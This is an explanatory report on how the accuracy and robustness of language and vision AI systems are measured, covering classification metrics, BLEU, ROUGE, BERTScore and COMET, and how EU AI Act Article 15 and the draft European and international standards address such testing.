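# Testing language and vision AI systems for accuracy and robustness

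## What do accuracy and robustness mean when an AI system is tested?

Language systems translate, summarise, transcribe speech and answer questions. Vision systems name the objects in a photograph, outline tumours in a scan or follow pedestrians through a video. To test such a system, an evaluator runs it on inputs whose correct outputs people have already established, then measures how closely the system's outputs match them. Developers use these tests to choose between models, and buyers use them to compare products. The results also matter legally in the EU, where the AI Act of 2024 requires the systems it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

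Accuracy is how correct a system's results are for its task. Robustness is how well the system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change. Evaluators can measure each in many ways.

### Accuracy and classification accuracy

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the number of correct answers divided by the total number of answers. The international specification for testing classifiers (systems that sort items into classes), which the Bureau of Indian Standards published unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), defines the word this way. European regulators use it more broadly. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks Europe's standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act, accuracy means a system's capability to perform the task its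 developers designed it for. The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it describes as one of several possible metrics. Calling the share of correct labels "classification accuracy" avoids the confusion.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program answering "no" to every photograph could score about as well without ever finding a case. A patient can therefore conclude almost nothing from the advertised figure alone about how well the app detects melanoma.

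### The parts of a test

The European draft standard *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) and the international draft standard *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (ISO/IEC) both describe evaluation as measuring the quality of a system's results to assess its functional suitability. Evaluation starts with a task, which is the kind of processing the system does, described independently of any particular use. Spotting pedestrians for a car and spotting weeds for a crop sprayer are both object detection, so evaluators can score both systems with the same methods.

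The task also limits what an evaluator can measure. In image classification, the system picks a label, so the evaluator counts right and wrong labels. In object detection, the system draws boxes around things, and the evaluator has to work out which box belongs to which object before counting. If the task is to fill in a missing part of a picture, many results would be acceptable, so counting correct answers doesn't work.

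The test set contains the items on which the evaluator scores the system. It should resemble the inputs the system will meet in use, and it must not overlap with the data used to build the system. Overlap can be hard to avoid. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a classifier that separates native from non-native speakers of Spanish. If one person's recordings are in both the training data and the test set, the classifier can recognise the voice and reproduce the label, even if no recording appears twice. Its score then overstates how well it will do with new speakers. Putting all of each speaker's recordings in either the training data or the test set prevents this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly suggest splitting melanoma photographs by patient, since one patient may contribute several images, but they note that this makes it harder to balance the test set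 on properties of the individual images.

The ground truth is the set of answers that the evaluator treats as correct. For text, these are often called references. Human annotators usually supply the answers, and they disagree with one another, sometimes a good deal in medicine. Evaluators can measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Where experts disagree, some of the system's apparent errors will come from disputable answers in the ground truth.

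A metric turns the system's outputs into a number, usually by comparing them with the ground truth. The protocol specifies everything else that could change that number, including how to match outputs to answers, how to average, which hardware and software to run, and what to do when a formula would divide by zero. CEN-CENELEC requires the computation of every quantitative metric to be fully reproducible.

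The last step is to report the results. A score alone is hard to interpret, so a useful report also gives the number and distribution of the test items, the reasons for choosing the metric, and the score of a trivial baseline, such as a program that always gives the most common answer. A benchmark is a task, test set, metric and protocol published together so that others can compare systems on them.

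### A worked example

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of moles, 50 of which show melanoma. The system labels 100 photographs as melanoma, of which 40 are correct and 60 are false alarms. A confusion matrix sorts all 1,000 photographs by the system's label and the true diagnosis.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers "yes" | 40 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) | 100 |
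| System answers "no" | 10 false negatives (FN) | 890 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The common classification metrics all come from these four counts. The last column shows what a program that always answers "no" would score on the same photographs.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | System | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / all | 93% | 95% |
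| Precision | Share of "yes" answers that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | undefined (0/0) |
| Recall | Share of real positives that the system finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of real negatives that the system clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 93.7% | 100% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.53 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and specificity | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

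The useless program scores two points higher than the other program on classification accuracy. For this reason, the Bureau of Indian Standards text advises against comparing models on this metric unless the classes are reasonably balanced. F1 and balanced accuracy both correctly rank the useless program lower.

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of its two ingredients. A program that answered "yes" to everything would have 100% recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is above 50%, but F1 comes out below 0.10. Evaluators who care more about one ingredient can use a variant, F-beta, in which a beta above 1 favours recall and a beta below 1 favours precision:

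F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

For the mole system, a beta of 2 gives a score of 0.67 and a beta of 0.5 gives 0.44. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the score does not change in proportion to beta, so an outsider who sees only the final score will struggle to tell what priorities went into it.

Each of these metrics gives a weight to each type of error, even if nobody chose the weights. Classification accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. Balanced accuracy, on this test set, counts a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, only because healthy moles outnumber melanomas 19 to 1. One alternative that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe is to set the weights explicitly, by multiplying the penalty for one type of error by a chosen factor. The mole system had 10 misses and 60 false alarms, while the trivial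 program had 50 misses and no false alarms, so the mole system scores better if a miss counts for more than one and a half false alarms. Choosing the factor is difficult because it means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some ethicists reject that comparison altogether.

Many tasks have more than two classes, so testers need a way to combine the results into one score. Macro averaging computes the metric separately for each class, treating that class as positive and all others as negative, and takes the plain mean. Micro averaging adds up the counts over all classes and then computes the metric. If "no melanoma" also counts as a class in the mole test, F1 is 0.53 for melanoma and 0.96 for "no melanoma", so macro F1 is about 0.75. Micro F1 is 0.93, the same as classification accuracy. Micro F1 and accuracy are always equal when every item has exactly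 one true label and one predicted label and the average covers all classes. For the program that always answers "no", macro F1 falls to 0.49 while micro F1 rises to 0.95.

Macro averaging is suitable when every class matters equally, however rare, and micro averaging when every item matters equally. A weighted average, which multiplies each class's score by its share of the items, favours the most common class. The choice of average can reverse a ranking, so the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires evaluators to report their reasons for it.

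### What a test covers

The mole test is an intrinsic evaluation because it scores the system on the task itself, using a set metric and labelled data. An extrinsic evaluation measures the system's effect on the application. CEN-CENELEC gives improved safety in autonomous driving as an example. For the mole system, an extrinsic evaluation might examine whether patients receive a diagnosis earlier and how many healthy people attend unnecessary appointments.

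Evaluators also choose how much of a product to test. Component evaluation measures one module, and system evaluation measures the whole application from end to end. Suppose a number-plate reader has one module that finds the plate and another that reads the characters. If the first finds 95% of plates and the second correctly reads 90% of those, the system reads about 86% of plates. This calculation holds only if the second module was tested on plates as cropped by the first. If the developers tested it on neatly cropped plates instead, they would need an end-to-end test to find the true rate.

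Engineers separate verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose. If the specification for the mole system requires 75% recall on this test set, the system passes verification with its 80%. It could still fail validation, perhaps because patients take their photographs in poor light, or because 75% recall was too low a requirement for detecting a cancer. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard, groups the two into one stage of a system's life, when evaluators compare measured performance with thresholds they set earlier. Machine-learning developers also use the term "validation set" for something different, the data used to tune a model before the final test. They must keep it separate from the test set, because tuning on the test items inflates the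 score.

### Robustness of what, and to what

CEN-CENELEC describes accuracy metrics as "point-in-time measurements". A good result under one set of test conditions does not guarantee stable performance under others. The ISO/IEC draft defines a robust system as one that maintains its normal performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition if it were taken literally, and no test could confirm that one had. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make robustness testable by asking which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and under which changes.

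Whether a system appears robust can depend on the performance measure. Suppose an evaluator repeats the mole test with slightly blurred photographs, and the system now flags 55 of them, 25 correctly. Recall drops from 80% to 50%, so the system misses half the cancers. But classification accuracy rises from 93% to 94.5% because there are fewer false alarms. An evaluator who measured only classification accuracy would conclude that blur does no harm.

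The changes come in two broad forms. A perturbation is a change, such as blur or a spelling error, that the evaluator makes to an input to see whether the output stays correct. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop or test a system and the data it meets in use. ISO/IEC also separates difficult conditions inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone or background chatter is inside the domain, and Austrian German is outside it. Evaluators can test the recogniser on Austrian speakers to show users what to expect, without implying that it ought to serve those speakers.

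A shift can be just a change in how common each kind of input is. If the mole system is moved to a specialist clinic where half the photographs show melanoma, and its recall and specificity stay the same, its precision rises from 40% to about 93% only because there are more melanomas to find. Developers who test on an evenly split set and then release the system to the general public will see the same change in reverse.

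Similar systems can need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, by altering the images to provoke mistakes. Another group trained the second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on images from the United States. Both groups compared the same metric before and after the change, but a good result on deliberately altered slides would not be evidence that a system works well on a new population of patients.

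In the simplest measurement of robustness, the evaluator runs the same test under expected and changed conditions and checks the difference in scores against a limit set beforehand. The smaller the drop, the more robust the system is to that change. But the drop means little without the starting score, because a program that always answers "no" scores the same on blurred images as on sharp ones, however inaccurate it is.

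The same score can be good for one use and bad for another, because errors do different harm in each. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a shoplifter detector with a filter that selects videos safe for children. A shop may accept a detector with 80% recall and 40% precision, but if the video filter had 40% precision, six in every ten videos shown would be harmful.

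## Which standards govern these tests, and how does the trustworthiness framework refer to them?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires accuracy and robustness testing for high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications and the AI in many medical devices. Lawmakers left the formulas, test sets and minimum scores to technical standards, and most of the European standards on the subject were still drafts in December 2026.

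### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text, which has five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-risk systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. |
| 2 | The Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities. |
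| 3 | The instructions for use state the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics. |
| 4 | Systems are as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. Systems that keep learning after release limit the risk that biased outputs become new inputs. |
| 5 | Systems resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. |

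The Act does not define accuracy. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read paragraph 3 as leaving the choice of metric to the provider, the company or body that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider of the mole system in the previous section could declare 93% classification accuracy or 80% recall, as long as the metric is relevant to the system's purpose. An annex to the Act narrows the choice a little. Nolte and colleagues read it as requiring the provider to measure accuracy both overall for the intended purpose and for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. A melanoma detector might therefore need separate figures for different skin tones.

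Paragraph 5 covers adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a system fail. Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to such inputs as robustness, but the Act classes it as cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues explain that paragraph 4 deals with accidental causes of failure and paragraph 5 with deliberate ones. If an ageing X-ray machine adds noise to the images a diagnostic system reads, paragraph 4 applies, but if an attacker adds the same noise to make the system miss a tumour, paragraph 5 does.

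The Commission first made this division in its 2021 proposal for the Act. In 2019, the expert group whose ethics guidelines shaped the Act still counted resilience to attack as part of "technical robustness". One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, still has the older wording.

Because of this division, a standard that covers only paragraph 4 can omit adversarial tests, and the provider would have to look for them in the planned cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 15 unchanged but added a rule for AI systems that also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If these systems meet the conditions in that law, they count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

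The Act is less clear about how robust a system has to be. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its more exact form for robustness. On that reading, the robustness duty is stricter than the cybersecurity duty, which only requires systems to be "resilient". They suggest this is because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over attackers. The robustness duty still has limits, since the European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the Act's risk management rules allow for some remaining risk.

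The Act also gives no measure of consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use the variance of a metric over time. If three monthly tests of the mole system gave recall of 80%, 79% and 81%, the variance would be low. Results of 90%, 60% and 90% have the same average but a much higher variance, and patients tested in the second month would have had a much worse system. The Act sets no limit on how much variance is acceptable, and some is unavoidable because each test draws a different sample.

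Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, whereas researchers mostly test models, which are one component. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider should assess each component separately and then work out the system's performance from the results. Separate results can overstate that performance, as with the number-plate reader in the previous section, unless someone also tests the system from end to end.

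### What the Commission asked the standards bodies to write

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of a law. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those for the AI Act through their joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025 with decision C(2025) 3871, partly to match the final text of the Act and partly because the work was late.

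The request covers ten subjects, with separate items for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC have to keep these three items consistent with each other, because Article 15 requires a system to achieve all of them together.

For accuracy, the standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure metrics and levels, and to validate that they are effective. Providers must consider the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when they do this. Where there is a good reason, the standards must also establish metrics and tools for particular kinds of AI system, which allows separate documents on language and vision. The robustness item is much shorter. It requires standards that cover everything in Article 15(4), but it doesn't list disturbances to test or give a method for measuring their effects.

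In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre expected a robustness standard to guide providers in choosing protective measures and to set the technical conditions under which they measure, monitor and report robustness. It did not expect an exhaustive catalogue of techniques, or one way of measuring robustness for every system.

Providers have a strong incentive to follow harmonised standards because doing so gives them a presumption of conformity. Under Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet only the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption starts once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a reference to the standard. The standards are voluntary, so a provider can show compliance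 in another way, but it must then do so without the presumption.

To make the coverage visible, the Commission requires each harmonised standard to include an annex, called Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act. It also restricts how standards may refer to one another:

- References must be clear and specific.
- Standards should avoid chains, in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third.
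- A clause that only points to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirements dealt with there.

### How the documents refer to one another

The JRC expected a few general standards to contain the core requirements for all high-risk systems and to refer to other documents for detail on particular types of system. The general standard for accuracy and robustness is the AI trustworthiness framework, a series numbered prEN 18229 ("EN" marks a European standard and "pr" a draft). StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated appeal for volunteers, says the framework is meant to address five items of the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It describes the search for accuracy and robustness experts as urgent.

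The draft of Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, contains general requirements for recording a system's activity and an annex that relates them to the AI Act. The draft also lists three standards as normative references, so some or all of their content becomes part of its own requirements. One covers quality management, another covers risk management, and the third is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. If the accuracy part follows the same pattern, it will contain the provider's duties and refer to other standards for the measuring methods.

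Three documents describe those methods. ISO/IEC 4213 covers classification, regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation. ISO/IEC 23282 covers language systems, and prEN 18281 covers computer vision. Two standards support the vision document: prEN 18288, which describes the tasks that vision systems perform, and prEN 18284, which covers dataset quality.

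The developers of the mole system would use them roughly as follows:

1. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a declared metric.
2. Part 4 of the framework, on accuracy, is to turn this into requirements for providers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector.
3. The developers use prEN 18288 to identify the task, which is classification.
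4. They look up that task in prEN 18281 to find suitable evaluation methods.
5. For classification, prEN 18281 refers them to ISO/IEC 4213, which contains the formulas for metrics such as recall and F1.

How much prEN 18281 contributes depends on the task. For classification, it mostly refers developers to other documents. For object detection, it relies on general metrics but adds rules for matching the system's boxes to the real objects. It fully specifies methods that exist only in computer vision. A system that describes photographs in words would need both the vision and language standards.

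If Part 4 makes prEN 18281 a normative reference, the fourth and fifth steps already form the kind of chain that the Commission wants to avoid. In the vision draft, CEN-CENELEC lists the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213 as a normative reference, but that edition covers only classification, and elsewhere the draft cites numbered clauses of an edition that ISO and IEC have not yet published. A developer who looks up those numbers in the 2022 edition could end up at the wrong clause.

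The vision draft's table of contents lists no annex relating the standard to the AI Act. Unless CEN-CENELEC adds one, a provider that follows only the vision standard gains no presumption of conformity. That presumption would have to come through Part 4, which needs substantial requirements of its own because it cannot be said to cover Article 15 if it only refers to the vision standard.

The vision draft, in turn, refers readers to the framework for a broader assessment of robustness. The draft's metrics can serve as inputs to that assessment, but they are only "point-in-time measurements". Article 15(1) requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, which a single test before release could not show. The draft adds that the choice, weighting and interpretation of metrics should also depend on where the system will operate and what its errors could cause.

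### The change of part numbers

The vision draft of March 2026 refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for that robustness assessment. This matches an earlier plan for the framework, shown in an older data sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website on standards. In that plan, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, gives the same subject for Part 2 and shows a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026.

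CEN-CENELEC then split the series into smaller parts. By May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness. The *AI trustworthiness framework* listings from DIN, the German standards institute, now include Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. DIN's entry for Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a standard on transparency.

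The vision draft's reference therefore leads to a document about transparency, when it should presumably lead to Part 5. The vision tests can still be used despite the error, because the reference appears in the description of the draft's scope and prEN 18229-2 is not among the draft's normative references. But if the number were corrected, providers would still have no text explaining how to use vision metrics in a robustness assessment, because DIN's entry for Part 5 shows a title and a start date but no draft.

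CEN-CENELEC can correct the reference before it publishes the vision standard, but its efforts to save time could prevent this. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures from October 2025 for the standards that support the AI Act. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft got a positive result at the enquiry, when national bodies and other interested parties comment on it, CEN-CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If the vision draft took this route, the first edition could appear with the wrong part number.

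### Stages and dates

The table shows the latest stage on record for each document as of December 2026. The entries for July 2026 come from Portail Qualité's list, so some of those documents may have advanced since then.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft in DIN's catalogue with the date January 2027 |
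| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project start, 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project start, 4 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | New edition in development, July 2026; 2022 edition available for classification |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | In development, July 2026 |
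| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of vision systems | Enquiry draft, March 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Vision tasks | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026; Official Journal reference October 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that EN 18286 was the first standard supporting the AI Act to be published. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. The Commission's request places quality management under Article 17 of the Act, so a provider that follows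 EN 18286 still has to show separately that its system is accurate and robust enough for Article 15.

The official deadlines for the other standards have passed or are about to. The Commission's decision of 23 June 2025 set a deadline of 31 August 2025. Slides from the Council of the EU give the new deadline as August 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's own target was the last quarter of 2026. Work on Parts 4 and 5 began only in August 2026, so they have almost no chance of meeting that target.

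These delays led lawmakers to postpone the legal duties. Article 15 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union, which cites the late standards among its reasons, set two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in employment, education or law enforcement.
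- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or are such a product themselves.

A system on the market before the date the rules apply to it generally has to comply only once its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the provider has to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit parts of Article 15 where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

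The progress of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of whether the accuracy and robustness standards will be ready. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected to open its enquiry within weeks, and the standard took effect as a harmonised standard about a year later. At that pace, Parts 4 and 5 would need to reach their enquiry by about the end of 2026 to gain an Official Journal reference before December 2027. They may well take longer, because the experts began work on them only in August.

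If the standards are late, providers will lack guidance, and some may also be unable to carry out their own conformity assessments. Some product laws let a manufacturer do this assessment without an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for standards, would also be enough.

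Several drafts are only partly free to read. Free samples of the vision draft and Part 1 contain their tables of contents and opening clauses, but the complete texts are on sale. For Part 4, StandICT.eu publishes a short statement of scope. Finished harmonised standards may be easier to obtain. The EU's Court of Justice recognised in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure, so the Commission notes in its request that people may be able to get them by applying for access to documents.

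### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and following it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It groups accuracy and robustness under one heading, "valid and reliable", and puts adversarial examples under another, "secure and resilient", which is close to the division in Article 15. For NIST, a robust system should not only keep its scores stable but also limit the harm it does to people when it operates in a setting its developers did not expect.

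## How is the accuracy of a language system measured?

A spam filter is either right or wrong about a message, so an evaluator can count its correct answers. Translation is harder to score, because professional translators may write different but equally good versions of the same sentence. The planned international standard for testing language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, covers both kinds of task, with methods ranging from simple counts to panels of human raters.

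### How the draft standard organises the methods

The draft was open for public comment from 6 September to 4 November 2026, according to SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), a page from the Finnish standards body. The table of contents in DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), the German edition, lists three groups of methods: automated metrics, human evaluation protocols, and criteria for analysing several aspects of quality or several types of error separately.

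The draft then sorts language tasks into nine prototypes, general patterns that many tasks share. Identifying the language of a text and identifying its topic both mean choosing a category, so the same metrics work for both. A long chapter after that covers individual tasks, from splitting text into words to lip reading. *Natural Language Processing*, a set of slides from the responsible committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), shows that the standard builds on an earlier technical report about these tasks, ISO/IEC TR 23281.

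The table gives seven of the nine prototypes, each with a typical task.

| Prototype | Typical task | Main metrics in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Identifying the language of a text | Classification accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
| Identification | Checking whether a voice belongs to a given person | The same, plus equal error rate |
| Segmentation | Finding where sentences end | Precision, recall, F1 |
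| Sequence labelling | Marking each word as a noun, verb and so on | Classification accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
| Grouping | Finding all the words that refer to the same person | Purity, Rand score, B3 |
| Ranking | Searching a collection of documents | Precision@K, recall@K, F1@K |
| Sequence generation | Translation, summarisation, speech recognition | Word error rate, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, COMET |

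Precision@K and recall@K measure only the first K results. If 4 of a search's first 10 results are relevant, and the collection holds 8 relevant documents, precision@10 is 40% and recall@10 is 50%. The equal error rate suits systems with adjustable strictness, such as a voice lock. It is the error rate at the setting where the lock rejects its owner as often as it admits a stranger.

Sequence generation has the most varied metrics, because the system writes its own text and the evaluator has to decide how close that text is to a reference.

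### Edit distance

The oldest approach counts the changes needed to turn the output into the reference. Speech recognition developers use word error rate, which allows three kinds of change: substituting a word, deleting one (the system left out a word) and inserting one (the system added a word). Software finds the alignment with the fewest changes. Here the reference has ten words:

| Reference | the | nurse | gave | the | patient | two | tablets | after | the | – | meal |
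|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | nurse | gave | – | patient | ten | tablets | after | the | evening | meal |

The output has one substitution ("ten" for "two"), one deletion ("the") and one insertion ("evening").

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%

A lower word error rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words. The metric gives every error the same weight. In a dosage instruction, a missing "the" may be harmless, while a mistaken "ten" could lead to an overdose.

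The error rate also depends on the scoring protocol. If the system writes "2" where the reference has "two", that counts as an error unless the evaluator first converts both texts to one style. Character error rate applies the same formula to characters, which is useful for handwriting and for languages written without spaces between words.

### N-gram overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

Edit distance works for speech because the speaker said one particular sequence of words. A translator can reorder a sentence without making a mistake, so translation researchers turned to metrics based on shared pieces of text. BLEU, long the standard metric for translation, measures how many of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference, for n from one to four.

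BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Each p is a precision. For example, p2 is the share of the output's two-word sequences that appear in the reference. An n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so if the output were "the" repeated ten times, only three of those words would match the reference above.

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could get high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of. If the output has c words and the reference has r, then:

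BP = 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c is smaller

The table shows scores for three translations, each compared with the same reference, "the nurse gave the patient two tablets after the meal". BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but researchers usually multiply it by 100.

| Output | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the nurse gave the patient two tablets after meals | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 0.89 | 77 |
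| the nurse gave the patient ten tablets after the meal | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 66 |
| the patient received two pills from the nurse after eating | 6/10 | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |

For the first output, the four precisions multiply to 5/9, and the fourth root of that is 0.863. The output is one word short, so the brevity penalty of 0.895 brings the score down to 0.77.

The third output is a correct paraphrase but scores zero because it shares no run of three or four words with the reference. The second gives five times the correct dose and scores 66. Software often avoids zeros by smoothing, for instance by counting half a match in place of the first zero and a quarter in place of the next. This raises the paraphrase's score to 13, which is still far below the second output's score.

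BLEU is designed to score whole test sets, adding up the n-gram counts over all sentences before computing the score. This averages out some of the unfairness to single sentences. Extra references also help, because a paraphrase has more chances to match. But a system that consistently words things differently from the reference translator will lose points throughout the test.

ROUGE, a family of metrics used mainly for summaries, was designed around recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, because a summary should include the important points. The first output above has 8 of the reference's 10 words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 80%. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even with gaps between them. For the paraphrase, one such series is "the patient two after", which gives a recall of 40%. Recall alone favors long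 summaries that include everything, so many evaluators report ROUGE as an F1 score.

### Why BLEU scores from different papers may not match

Before counting n-grams, software has to split the text into units, a step called tokenisation. Suppose the reference and the first output in the table both end with a full stop. If the software splits only at spaces, "meal." and "meals." are single units that don't match, and BLEU stays at 77. If it treats the full stop as a separate unit, BLEU drops to 71, even though the translation is the same.

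In 2018 Matt Post compared the settings that translation researchers commonly used to compute BLEU and found that scores for the same output differed by up to 1.8 points. Papers often left these settings out, so readers could not tell whether a higher score came from a better system or a different tokeniser. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that does the tokenisation itself and prints a line recording its settings.

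The organisers of the metrics task at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used this program in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the full settings, including separate tokenisers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The organisers also found that a gap of 0.87 BLEU between two systems gave 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant. A gap of 3.0 was needed for the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. The 1.8 points that Post found lie between these thresholds, so they could look like a real improvement by the first but not the second.

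### Embeddings and learned metrics

BLEU treats "pills" and "tablets" as no more alike than "pills" and "bicycles". BERTScore reduces this problem by using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces for each word or word fragment in its context. Words with similar uses tend to get similar embeddings. The metric works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each word of the output and the reference into an embedding.
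2. The software computes the similarity of every output word to every reference word, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. For each output word it takes the best match in the reference and averages these values to get precision. Doing the same from the reference's side gives recall.
4. It combines the two into an F1 score.

Suppose the reference is "two tablets" and the output is "two pills". If "two" has a similarity of 1.0 with itself and "pills" has a similarity of 0.9 with "tablets", precision and recall are both 0.95. Exact word matching would give 0.5 for both. But "two" and "ten" also appear in similar contexts, so a wrong dose may lower the score only slightly.

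COMET is a learned metric, a model trained to predict the scores that people gave to earlier translations. According to Lavie and colleagues, COMET-22 takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input, and was trained partly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. The ISO/IEC draft lists two forms of COMET, one that predicts a rating and one that learns to rank translations. A related metric, COMETKiwi, needs no reference, so developers can use it on text that nobody has translated.

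Learned metrics become less reliable when developers also use them to build translation systems. A system trained to score well on COMET may learn to produce translations that COMET overrates. Lavie and colleagues tested this by leaving out the systems that had likely been tuned on metrics. COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, where 1 is perfect agreement, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used to train it.

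### Matching names and other spans

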